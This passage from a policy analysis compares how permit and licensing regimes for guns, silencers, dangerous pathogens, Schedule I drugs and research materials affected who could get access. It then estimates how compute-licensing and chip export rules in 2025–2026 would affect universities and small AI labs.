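The police refused only 400 of the 77,000, or about one in 200. But New Jersey lets them refuse anyone whose character or temperament they consider unsuitable, and gun-rights groups say officers use this power unfairly. One man said he lost a job in armed security because he was refused a permit. He and others have won appeals, which take time and often a lawyer.

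*N.J. Permit to Carry Dashboard Reveals Startling Discoveries*, an article on the gun-rights news site AmmoLand, gives state figures by race. The rates in this table are calculated from its counts.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 18,964 | 4,115 |
| Refused on any ground | 102 (0.54%) | 55 (1.34%) |
| Refused on the subjective ground | 52 (0.27%) | 26 (0.63%) |
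| Refused on other grounds | 50 (0.26%) | 29 (0.70%) |

Black applicants were about two and a half times as likely to be refused as white applicants. The gap is just as wide for other grounds, such as criminal convictions, as for the subjective ground that critics blame, so removing discretion would probably have left much of it in place. The numbers are small. If the police had refused Black applicants at the white rate, they would have turned down 22 instead of 55.

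North Carolina required a permit from the county sheriff to buy a handgun until it repealed the law in March 2023. Republican supporters of the repeal cited a law review article that found that sheriffs rejected Black applicants at nearly three times the rate of white applicants. They left out the article's warning that conclusions about bias were speculative without the reasons for each refusal and data from every county (quoted in WFAE's *A look at the efficacy and alleged racial bias*, 2023).

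Where an applicant lived may also have mattered. Between 2021 and the repeal, New Hanover County turned down just over 500 of some 18,000 applications, and 61 of those refusals, about 12%, were for poor moral character. In neighbouring Brunswick County, about a third of refusals were for this reason. The counties may have had different applicants, but the same person might also have passed in one and failed in the other.

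A sheriff's spokesman said the office had used this discretion to refuse a permit to a woman with a clean record because the boyfriend she lived with was a gang member with a felony conviction. He might well have been the real buyer, and a federal background check would have missed him because it covers only the applicant. If he wasn't, she lost a legal right because of someone else's record.

Local checks caught many people whom the federal check passed. WRAL's editorial *Pistol purchase permit repeal endangers lives, Cooper needs to veto it* (2021) cites a state senator's figure of more than 2,300 such people in one year in Mecklenburg County alone. It is unknown how many of them were dangerous.

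WFAE's *North Carolina gun sales spike after purchase permit law repealed* (2024) used federal background checks as a stand-in for gun sales and reported more than 83,000 checks in April 2023, after the repeal. The rise in checks probably overstates the rise in sales, because buyers with a sheriff's permit had been able to skip the federal check at the shop. Without those permits, checks would have gone up even if sales hadn't.

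There is much stronger evidence that letting officials decide who could carry a gun made people safer. Donohue and colleagues cite 19 recent studies that found violent crime tends to rise when more people carry guns. One of those studies estimated that violent crime was 13% to 15% higher ten years after a state began giving permits to everyone not specifically disqualified. The Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* adds that when states dropped the permit requirement altogether, firearm assaults began rising before the new law took effect, perhaps because gun owners had already started carrying more often. Officials' power to refuse a permit, which applicants resented more than any other part of the system, also seems to have protected people the most.

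Some people gain from a licence because others can infer something about them from it. In *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), the economists Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared workers on either side of American state borders where only one state licensed an occupation. They estimated that a licence reduces the number of people in the occupation by 17% to 27% on average, with a larger reduction among white workers than among Black workers. Their other study, *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing*, suggests why. Among men with licences, the wage gap between Black and white workers was 43% smaller than among men without. Part of the benefit came from licences that people with felony convictions can't get, which reassured employers who might otherwise have guessed at a Black applicant's record from his race. This helps only the people who get the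 licence, and not those barred from it by an old conviction.

### A $200 tax, from prohibitive to zero

In 1934 Congress passed the National Firearms Act, mainly because of gang crime. It covered machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and a few other weapons. Buyers had to send in fingerprints, pass a background check, register the weapon, wait for approval and pay $200. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Firearms Act and P.L. 119-21* (2025) explains that $200 was the average price of a machine gun at the time, and that Congress meant to discourage or eliminate sales.

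Congress never raised the main tax from its 1934 level of $200, which was worth about $4,800 in 2025 money, according to Reason's *Gun Rights Groups Welcome the Demise of Illogical and Constitutionally Dubious Federal Firearm Taxes*. By 2025, inflation had reduced the burden on a buyer to about a twenty-fourth of the original. The tax had excluded nearly everyone in 1934, but now a hobbyist could afford it.

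But inflation can't explain most of the boom of the past two decades. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which runs the system, processed 41,579 forms under the Act in the 2005 fiscal year and 1,507,443 in 2025, 36 times as many, according to its *Data & Statistics*. These totals include forms from dealers and manufacturers. Consumer prices rose by roughly two thirds over the same period, which cut the real value of the tax by only about 40%.

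Shorter waits probably helped. ATF (2026) announced that approving a transfer to a buyer took about 150 days in 2021 and about 18 by July 2026, even though applications had nearly tripled. In October, electronic applications took four or five days on average. People who applied on paper waited 18 to 20 days, so the improvement was smaller for them.

On 1 January 2026 the tax fell to zero for everything except machine guns and "destructive devices" such as grenades. The registration, fingerprint and approval requirements stayed in place for about nine more months, so the tax was the only legal change in that period. The next table gives applications to transfer a silencer, the most popular of these items. The figures up to February come from a records request reported in GunsAmerica's *Silencer Form 4s Exploded After the Tax Hit $0*. The last row subtracts the earlier 2026 figures from the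 total for the year to 5 November in ATF's *Current Processing Times* (2026).

| Period | Silencer applications a month |
|---|---|
| 2025, average | 60,972 |
| January 2026 | 240,321 |
| February 2026 | 147,313 |
| March to 5 November 2026 | about 120,000 |

Some of the January rush came from people who had waited for the tax to end, but they explain only a little of the increase. Congress had passed the change in July 2025, and applications fell to 43,965 in October. Buyers completed 746,380 silencer transfers in 2024, according to America's 1st Freedom's *More than a Quarter Million Suppressor eForms Have Been Processed*. Applications in the last three months of 2025 were about 30,000 below that pace. By early November 2026, applications for the year had exceeded the 2025 rate by about 750,000. Demand stayed at roughly twice its old level long after the people who had waited should have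 applied.

This is a surprisingly large response. If a silencer costs $800 before tax, removing the tax makes it 20% cheaper, and few products sell twice as well after a 20% discount. Faster approvals and publicity must have contributed. The result doesn't contradict Donohue and colleagues, since buying a silencer is different from getting a permit to carry a gun, but it is a reason not to assume that a modest fee never matters.

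The tax cut's effect on poorer buyers is less clear, because the published figures count applications rather than people and don't include income. GunsAmerica notes that federal checks for these items only doubled in January, from 3,000 to 6,000 a day, while applications grew much faster. So some buyers were getting several silencers at once, which fits collectors taking advantage of the lower tax better than newcomers who could finally afford one.

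Homemade silencers give the clearest hint that the tax had excluded people with little money. Someone who built one from $100 of parts owed the same $200 as someone who bought an expensive model, which tripled the cost of the homemade one. People filed fewer than 2,000 applications to make a silencer in 2025, and 47,574 in 2026 by 5 November. Other rules may have held the 2025 number down, and plenty of well-off people enjoy building things. Still, a flat fee matters most to people who want the cheapest version, and the increase was by far the largest for homemade silencers.

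Refusals have not been the main obstacle for silencer buyers. The ATF approved about 97% of the silencer transfer applications it finished in 2026, and the other 3% includes withdrawn applications.

In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the Act's registration requirement rested on Congress's power to tax and was invalid once the tax was zero. His order protected only the plaintiffs and their customers, but on 9 October the ATF stopped enforcing approval and registration for these items nationwide, according to National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations*. Buyers must still pass the ordinary background check, and about 15 states still require the federal process, according to KSAT's *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026).

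Buyers no longer pay a fee, but they now face a legal risk. The Act is still law, and The Trace's *Major Parts of the 1934 National Firearms Act Have Been Suspended* points out that a later government could enforce it again. The ATF warns that unregistered items would then be contraband, and that owners would face felony penalties and generally couldn't register the items afterwards. Buyers can still register voluntarily, at no charge and with a wait of a few days, so the people most at risk are those who never hear about the warning.

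The registration system was meant to keep easily hidden or quiet weapons away from criminals. Lickenbrock (2026), writing for the gun-control group Everytown in *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*, argues that the Act has protected the public. He counts at least five mass shootings with short-barrelled AR-15 rifles and mentions the silencer used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. These cases show that the weapons are dangerous, but not how many crimes the Act prevented, and it is much too early for crime figures to show any effect of the October change.

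### Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act that October and a bioterrorism law in 2002. Together, the laws required laboratories to register before keeping certain dangerous germs and toxins, called select agents, and required everyone with access to them to pass a government background check. They barred some people from access, including convicted felons and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism.

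Many scientists expected research to shrink and become concentrated in a few large institutions. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues tested this in 2010, in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They compared published papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws didn't restrict.

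After 2002, the number of papers, authors and newcomers grew each year, and more organisations took part. The work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, as people worried about small labs would have feared most.

The cost of each paper, however, rose to between two and five times its earlier level. Guards, locks, record-keeping and inspections must account for some of this. But the government was also spending heavily on defence against biological weapons, and a field that suddenly gets much more money has to spend much of it on buildings and training before any papers appear. Dias and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of the rules from those of the funding, because *Klebsiella* research didn't get a similar increase in funding.

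The funding probably also explains why smaller institutions didn't disappear, since a laboratory with a new federal grant could use it to pay for the security. The result might have been very different if Congress had passed the same laws without the money, and the study doesn't show how a laboratory without a grant would have managed. The study found that authors moved in and out of the field faster than before, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*. Researchers may have found the rules tiresome and left, or the money may have attracted people for a single project.

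The rules excluded some individuals regardless of cost. A doctoral student from a barred country couldn't work with these organisms, even in a well-funded laboratory. Papers don't list applicants who were turned away, so researchers can't count them by studying publications.

The rules' effect on safety is hard to judge because attacks of this kind are so rare. The FBI eventually concluded that an American scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory had sent the letters. He died before trial. If the FBI was right, a rule that only kept outsiders away from anthrax wouldn't have stopped him, but closer checks on people who already had access might have.

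### Schedule I drugs and the year of waiting

Schedule I is the most restricted class of drugs under American law. It covers drugs such as heroin and LSD that the government considers to have no accepted medical use and a high risk of abuse. A scientist who wants to study one must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), submit a research plan and store the drug securely. These requirements are meant to keep drugs from getting out of laboratories.

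The DEA's fee is small compared with the cost of the delay. In 2020 the agency set the fee for researchers at $296 a year. Nora Volkow, as director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. If a grant pays a junior scientist $60,000 a year to do the work, a year's delay costs about 200 times the fee. A researcher whose only grant is for that project may have to return the grant.

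In 2019 the DEA announced that the number of people registered to study marijuana, then in Schedule I, had risen 41% in two years, from 384 to 542. That is still a small number for one of the most widely used drugs in the country. The DEA counted people rather than institutions, and its figures don't show whether the new registrants came from rich universities or poor ones.

In Britain, the psychiatrist James Rucker wrote in the *BMJ* in 2015 that a licence to hold the equivalent class of drugs cost about £5,000 and that only four hospitals had one. He estimated that clinical research on psychedelic drugs cost five to ten times as much as research on less restricted drugs such as heroin, which British hospitals can hold without this licence. Rucker was arguing for looser rules, and his figures are more than ten years old. £5,000 is not much for a hospital, so the price can hardly explain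 why so few had a licence. Inspections, delays and the scarcity of legal suppliers are likelier explanations.

The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, permanently placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I and made research on Schedule I drugs easier. A scientist already registered for Schedule I or II drugs can start qualifying research 30 days after notifying the DEA. A scientist without a registration should get a decision within 45 days of supplying the necessary information. One registration can cover several sites in the same city or county, and members of a registered researcher's team don't each need their own.

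These changes rightly target the delay, but the faster route is mainly for research that certain federal departments carry out or pay for, and for trials under the Food and Drug Administration's rules for experimental drugs. A pharmacologist with a small private grant and no clinical trial must still use the slower route. Researchers who already had federal money may therefore gain the most, although the law is too new for good evidence on who has used it.

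### Easier access to mice and satellite images

Two other fields show what happened when restrictions on scientists eased. The restrictions came from patents in one field and the sale of data in the other, not from concern for public safety, so cheaper access put nobody in danger, though the owners lost some income.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to two important kinds of genetically engineered mice. OncoMice reliably develop cancer, and Cre-lox mice let a scientist switch off a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont wanted a share of the sales from anything researchers discovered with the mice, some oversight of their work, and limits on passing the animals to colleagues. In 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the National Institutes of Health to drop most of these conditions for academic scientists.

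*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) compared citations of the papers that introduced these mice with citations of papers that introduced other engineered mice, which the agreements didn't cover. Citations of the first set rose significantly more after the agreements. Much of the growth came from new lines of research, and from scientists and institutions that hadn't previously built on the mouse in question.

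The study is only indirect evidence that less well-funded researchers gained, because it didn't sort researchers by budget and a newcomer isn't necessarily poor. The reason for the change is clearer. DuPont's conditions made access slow and uncertain, which a larger grant wouldn't have solved. A university lawyer asked to sign away part of an unknown future invention might take months to agree, or refuse.

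The best evidence on distribution comes from Landsat, the American satellites that have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. When a private company sold the images in the 1980s and 1990s, an image could cost about $4,400, and buyers couldn't freely share it. The government lowered the price to around $600 in 1999 and made the images free in 2008. Buying 20 images for a study would have cost $88,000 at the company's price and $12,000 at the 1999 price, while the same images have been free since 2008.

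Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan examined the results in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020), matching about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors to the nearly 3,000 places studied. Better access to data led to more and better research. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained disproportionately, and newcomers often studied neglected regions near their homes.

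An institution's rank is a closer measure of its budget than anything in the studies of guns, pathogens or mice, though the two are not the same. Price must have mattered a great deal, since $88,000 could exceed a small group's whole grant. But the sharing restrictions also ended, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from the price change alone. A scientist in a poor country who couldn't afford an image at $600 might still have got one from a colleague who was now free to share it.

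## How licensing access to computing power would affect universities and small labs

Most academic groups have too few chips to reach any training threshold, so rules about training are less likely to affect them than compute-access licensing, which applies when a lab buys, rents or pools chips.

### What academic researchers have

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, for days at a time. Better-off respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing. Some waited two or three days to use their institution's GPUs, and 41% couldn't run a job across several machines, which limits the size of the models they can train.

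Four A100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take more than six years to reach 10^23 FLOP, the lower European threshold.

The survey was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so frustrated researchers may have been more likely to answer. It also asked only what one person or project could use, and a whole university has more. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a National Science Foundation workshop, puts a typical campus cluster at a few hundred data-centre GPUs, which many research groups have to share.

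Universities also differ greatly in their computing resources. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found that 55 of 64 German universities run at least one cluster, but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences do. Researchers in Germany often already need permission to use a cluster. Twelve clusters require a peer-reviewed proposal, and ten are open only to particular research groups, which can shut out students who need a cluster for a thesis.

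*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that yearly research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending in the bottom quarter hardly changed. It also reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from a university.

It is less clear how much a shortage of chips holds back academic research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences. A small share of the papers accounted for much of the reported GPU capacity, but capacity explained little of the difference in how often papers were cited. So a group with few chips can still do influential work. But the study could include only experiments that researchers ran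 and published, and a shortage of chips does harm mainly by preventing experiments.

### What money already rules out

A well-equipped academic group with 256 H100s would have 64 times as many chips as the typical survey respondent could use. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, the chips would together perform about 10^17 FLOP per second.

| Training run | Time on 256 H100s | Rent at $2.74 an hour |
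|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 11 days | $190,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 113 days | $1.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 years | $19 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 31 years | $190 million |

Buying the chips would cost about $8 million at the 2024 prices that Khandelwal and colleagues give, not counting the network that connects them. Renting them for a year would cost $6.1 million. According to Allen and Taufer, that is also the median yearly spending on computing research at major research universities in the American states that get the least federal research money. A university with that level of spending would have to use all of it to rent the chips, leaving nothing for staff. The median at similar universities in the other states is $14.9 million.

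Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) tentatively estimated that the computing power in operation at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 16 million H100s, and that the five richest labs had under half of it. The imagined group's chips would make up about one 60,000th of the total. Google and Meta use a lot of the computing power outside those five labs to choose advertisements and videos, and cloud companies rent much of the rest to businesses.

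Universities may find it harder to rent chips in future. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's computing power and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years. It considers the two companies the most likely cause of a 30% rise in the price of a GPU-hour in early 2026. After a rise of that size, a fixed grant can rent 23% fewer GPU-hours.

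Most academic groups couldn't pay for a training run above 10^24 FLOP this year, so requiring a licence for one would make no difference to them, but requiring a licence to buy a single server with eight chips could affect many of them.

### Identity checks at cloud companies

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and governments could require the same of companies that rent out chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes rules under which a cloud company would check who ultimately owns a customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the chips for. The customer supplies the documents, and the cloud company decides whether to accept them. Ansari thinks this needs some engineering but no new research, and notes that the 2023 American order, since revoked, included identity checks on foreign customers.

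A university should pass the check easily, since it has a public legal identity and a purchasing office. A startup would have to explain who its investors are, and an independent researcher may have a passport but no company records. The cost of the check could matter more than the result. Suppose a manual check costs the cloud company $300. That is a tiny share of the revenue from a customer who spends $190,000, but over a third of the revenue from the $800 fine-tuning run described earlier. A cloud company might reasonably stop accepting customers that small.

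One proposal that Ansari summarises would avoid most of this. Cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at anyone's code or data. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP and the first warning came at a tenth of it, a customer would have spent about $1.9 million before receiving one. The scheme would spare nearly all small users, but a customer could avoid the warning by spreading its work over several cloud companies. That would be easier for a determined evader than for a university that has to buy from approved suppliers.

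Most of the academics in the 2024 survey rented no computing power, so identity checks would barely affect them. But if a law counted a shared campus cluster as a cloud service, the university would have to check the identities of outside users, such as visiting scientists and startups founded by its graduates.

### Registering clusters and counting what chips do

Registration applies to whoever owns or runs the hardware. The 2023 order's reporting duty covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. The imagined group's 256 H100s fall far below that threshold but would exceed the 16-chip limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Filling in a form might take a campus computing office a few hours, but moving a cluster to a monitored site could stop research for weeks.

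Registration shows a government where chips are but not how people use them. Cloud companies' billing records give some indication of use, and Ansari rates using these records as possible today. Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether a cluster is training an AI model, and it was right 95% of the time in tests on cooperative users. If a campus cluster ran 10,000 jobs a year and the software did equally well there, it would misclassify about 500 of them, and someone would have to answer the resulting questions.

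A more ambitious idea is to build a meter into the chip. In one design, each chip can perform a set number of operations, then stops working until someone with the right cryptographic key renews its allowance. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Universities would probably get them later, because they keep chips for a long time. Many respondents in 2024 were using the A100 and the RTX 3090, both from 2020.

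A meter that records only total computation would suit universities badly, because it couldn't distinguish one large training run from thousands of small student projects. If the group's 256 chips are always busy, they perform 10^24 FLOP every 113 days in either case. To tell the two apart, the meter would have to record which chips were working together on the same job. Such a meter is harder to build and reveals more about the research. Tamper-proof chips could also obstruct academics who study hardware, since their experiments sometimes involve altering how a chip behaves.

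### Chips in return for joining a scheme

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using access to chips as a reward. A government would let a company accumulate a very large number of advanced chips only if the company accepted the rules for frontier models. Those rules might eventually include a risk assessment and official approval before each large training run. Data centres would send auditors anonymised usage reports.

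Belfield argues that no university, startup or open-source group could afford the "very large" training runs he has in mind, so the rules would affect only the largest companies and their partners. That seems right for the domestic scheme, if governments define "very large" as he does. But he assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing more compute, and says the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms changed that. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models is evidence that better algorithms are starting to change it.

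The international version would affect small labs much more. Belfield suggests an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency certified their AI regulation. A university in a country that stayed out would lose access to new chips even if its work was harmless, and it couldn't apply for access itself, because only its government could join. Belfield would start with a chip registry and random audits, which a university in a member country could probably manage.

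### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, the most detailed chip-licensing rule so far. It set up a worldwide licensing system for American AI chips and divided countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 allied countries, such as Germany, Japan and Britain, faced no restrictions in practice. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained under tight controls. All other countries, including Switzerland, Poland, Israel, Brazil and Singapore, were in the middle group.

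Most small buyers in the middle group wouldn't have needed a licence. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs were exempt and didn't count towards a country's limit, and universities and medical institutions were among the likely beneficiaries. Larger orders from buyers without a special trusted status counted towards a shared limit of 50,000 GPUs per country.

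The legal limit for the exemption was 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) per buyer per year, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A chip's TPP is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832, so the exemption allowed each buyer 1,699 H100s per year.

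The exemption was generous for a university. At the sustained speed assumed here, 1,699 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in less than six months. They would also have cost about $51 million at 2024 prices, so nearly every university in the middle group would have run out of money long before reaching the exemption's limit.

Shared national clusters were the exception. One of Khandelwal's respondents mentioned a Swiss project that would give the country's universities 10,000 H100s. A single buyer would have needed almost six years' worth of exemptions to buy that many. Six universities could have bought them between them in one year without a licence, unless officials treated that as evasion. The framework therefore made it easier to own several small clusters than one large one, even though a small university can use far more chips through a large shared cluster than it could buy itself.

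Medium-sized companies would have had the most trouble. A startup in Warsaw that wanted 5,000 H100s would have been far above the exemption. It could have sought trusted status, which allowed up to 320,000 GPUs by the end of 2027 but required meeting demanding security standards and completing what Morrison Foerster calls an extensive application process. Otherwise it would have needed an ordinary licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that how officials reviewed such an application would depend on whether the country had used up its quota. The startup's chances could therefore have depended on how many chips a rival had already ordered.

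All of this is inferred from the text of the rule, because the government never enforced it. Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department later called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The government did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

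### The rules since November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out. Sales to about 40 other countries already required one, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Switzerland and Poland aren't among these countries, so universities there face fewer restrictions than they would have under the old framework.

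Universities in the five newly added countries are worse off than under the old framework. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the government removed the exemption for small orders. A Brazilian university could have bought 1,699 H100s a year under the framework, but its supplier may now need a licence for a single server. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if someone reports the shipments every month. An American university's campus in Singapore would probably qualify, while the National University of Singapore would not.

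The seller applies for the licence, and the American government charges no fee. Officials normally have 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the President, not counting time spent waiting for information. Ninety days is about 8% of a three-year grant, and in that time the imagined group could have completed most of a 10^24 FLOP run. As with restricted drugs, the delay is probably a greater burden on researchers than the application. A seller with a large order from a telecoms company and a small one from a university also has a reason to do the paperwork for the larger order first.

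The rule's other main part covers rented computing power. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or 21 other arms-embargoed countries, or in Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates this is 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The data centre has to show the seller how it checks its customers and their owners. If it can't, the law presumes the seller knew about the forbidden use.

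A group in Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China, could rent 256 H100s, or 4.1 million TPP, without passing the limit on its own. If it rented 256 B300s instead, it would have 13.8 million TPP, and the data centre's suppliers would need a licence. The limit tightens as chips improve, much as a fixed training threshold does.

The group could also have trouble if its own use were below the limit. The rule refers to computing provided to "companies", in the plural, which suggests that officials would add up the computing used by all of a data centre's customers from the listed countries. If a large Chinese firm already rented 600 H100s there, the group's 256 would take the total past the limit of 758. If the data centre had to turn one of them away, it would presumably keep the larger customer.

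Small data centres face a separate risk. The government now interprets a 2023 rule as covering chips in any foreign data centre where a customer from a listed country uses more than half of the computing power. Because the test is based on share of use, it can apply to a facility with only 400 chips if the Hong Kong group rents 256 of them.

The same group could apparently rent chips in Texas, because the rule covers only data centres abroad. Congress may close that gap. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access by foreigners, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had previously advised that renting out computing wasn't an export, and doubts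 about its authority could lead to a lawsuit.

### Which rules would reach 256 chips

The table shows how each scheme would treat the imagined group if it owned 256 H100s, except where it says otherwise.

| Scheme | Effect on the group |
|---|---|
| 2023 American order, now revoked | No report, since the cluster is about 400 times too small |
| AI Diffusion Framework, never enforced | In Switzerland or Brazil, no licence; the chips use 15% of one year's exemption |
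| November 2026 rule, buying | In Brazil or Singapore, the seller needs a licence; in Switzerland or Germany, it doesn't |
| November 2026 rule, renting abroad | A Hong Kong group is below the TPP limit by itself, but other customers or the 50% test could bring it in |
| Belfield's domestic scheme | Probably none |
| Belfield's international agreement | No new advanced chips if the group's country isn't certified |
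| Draft superintelligence treaty | Monitored site; approval for a run of 10^23 FLOP, and a ban on 10^25 |

Chip licensing mainly burdens researchers outside the United States. Only the draft treaty would clearly affect a group at an American university. American researchers might even benefit from the restrictions abroad, if they caused November's fall in chip rental prices.

### Foreign students and researchers in poorer countries

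The November rule applies based on where an organisation has its headquarters, not on an individual's nationality. An Iranian doctoral student using the campus cluster at a German or American university shouldn't trigger it, because the university has the chips. Other American laws can still affect such a student. The United States has separate sanctions on Iran, and its export law treats giving certain technical information to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Using a computer doesn't ordinarily involve receiving the designs of its chips, but a student who works on chip design might have a problem under the export law.

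Universities may be more cautious than the law requires. In 2025, COGR, an association of American research universities, commented on a different export rule that also depended on checking who owned foreign organisations. It predicted that many universities would decline useful collaborations because they couldn't verify a partner's ownership and would be liable for mistakes made in good faith. The government has since suspended that rule, so the prediction is untested. Similar caution seems plausible with chips, particularly at universities where one person handles all export compliance.

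The embargoed countries include China and Russia, but also some of the poorest countries in the world. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea and Haiti, among others. Few labs there could afford hundreds of H100s, so the 12 million TPP limit will rarely matter to them. A more likely problem is that a foreign cloud company will turn away a customer in Kinshasa because checking the customer would cost more than the company would earn from the sale.

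It is unclear whether the rental rule covers universities. The bureau's summary refers to "companies" in embargoed countries, but its explanation of the rule also uses "entity", which would include a university. A cautious supplier will assume the broader meaning. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips. This makes a licence possible for researchers in China, but a university there still needs a supplier willing to apply for one.

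In many places, computing power was scarce before any of these rules existed. A respondent in Oman told Khandelwal and colleagues in 2024 that GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East, and a professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster. The professor needs money, while the researcher in Oman may need money, a supplier and, depending on the rules at the time, a foreign government's consent.

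### Research that needs large runs

Most academic AI research doesn't involve training large models. In the 2024 survey, 70–80% of respondents used GPUs for fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% pre-trained language models or other models from scratch, and those had fewer than a billion parameters. Most independent safety research is probably similar, and a few chips are often enough to test a model that someone else has trained.

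Researchers can't answer some questions with a finished model. To test whether removing dangerous biology papers from the training data keeps a model from learning how to make a pathogen, for example, a safety group has to train at least two models, one with the papers and one without. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Training each version three times, to rule out luck, brings the total to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $240,000 on rented chips or take two weeks on the 256 chips.

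In the United States, no existing rule would stop the group from doing this, but few groups have the money. In Singapore, it would need a licence to buy the chips. Under the draft treaty, it would need approval, or an exemption for safety research, wherever it was.

When outsiders can't afford such experiments, mistakes last longer. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its success was at first credited largely to one feature of the training method, and about three years passed before better-controlled experiments showed that this feature mattered less than had been thought. A similar delay in safety research could leave companies relying for years on a safeguard that doesn't work.

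An independent group that can't get enough chips can ask a company for access to its computing clusters. The National Science Foundation workshop found that some academics already use the clusters of Google, Meta and Nvidia through joint projects and student internships, with hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. That is more than any university in the 2024 survey offered one person. But the company chooses whom to admit, and it is probably less willing to admit a group that wants to show that its safety methods fail. If licensing made chips harder for outsiders to obtain, more independent groups would have to depend on a company's permission.

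## Who gets in when using a finished model needs permission

Nearly all smaller developers use models that someone else trained. For a startup whose product runs on Claude or GPT, losing access would do far more damage than a reporting duty. In 2026 the companies that make the strongest models began choosing who could use them, and the US government soon began taking part in those decisions.

### From Mythos to the August framework

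On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to release it publicly. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan for about 50 organisations to use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything as good.

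President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and officials can help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

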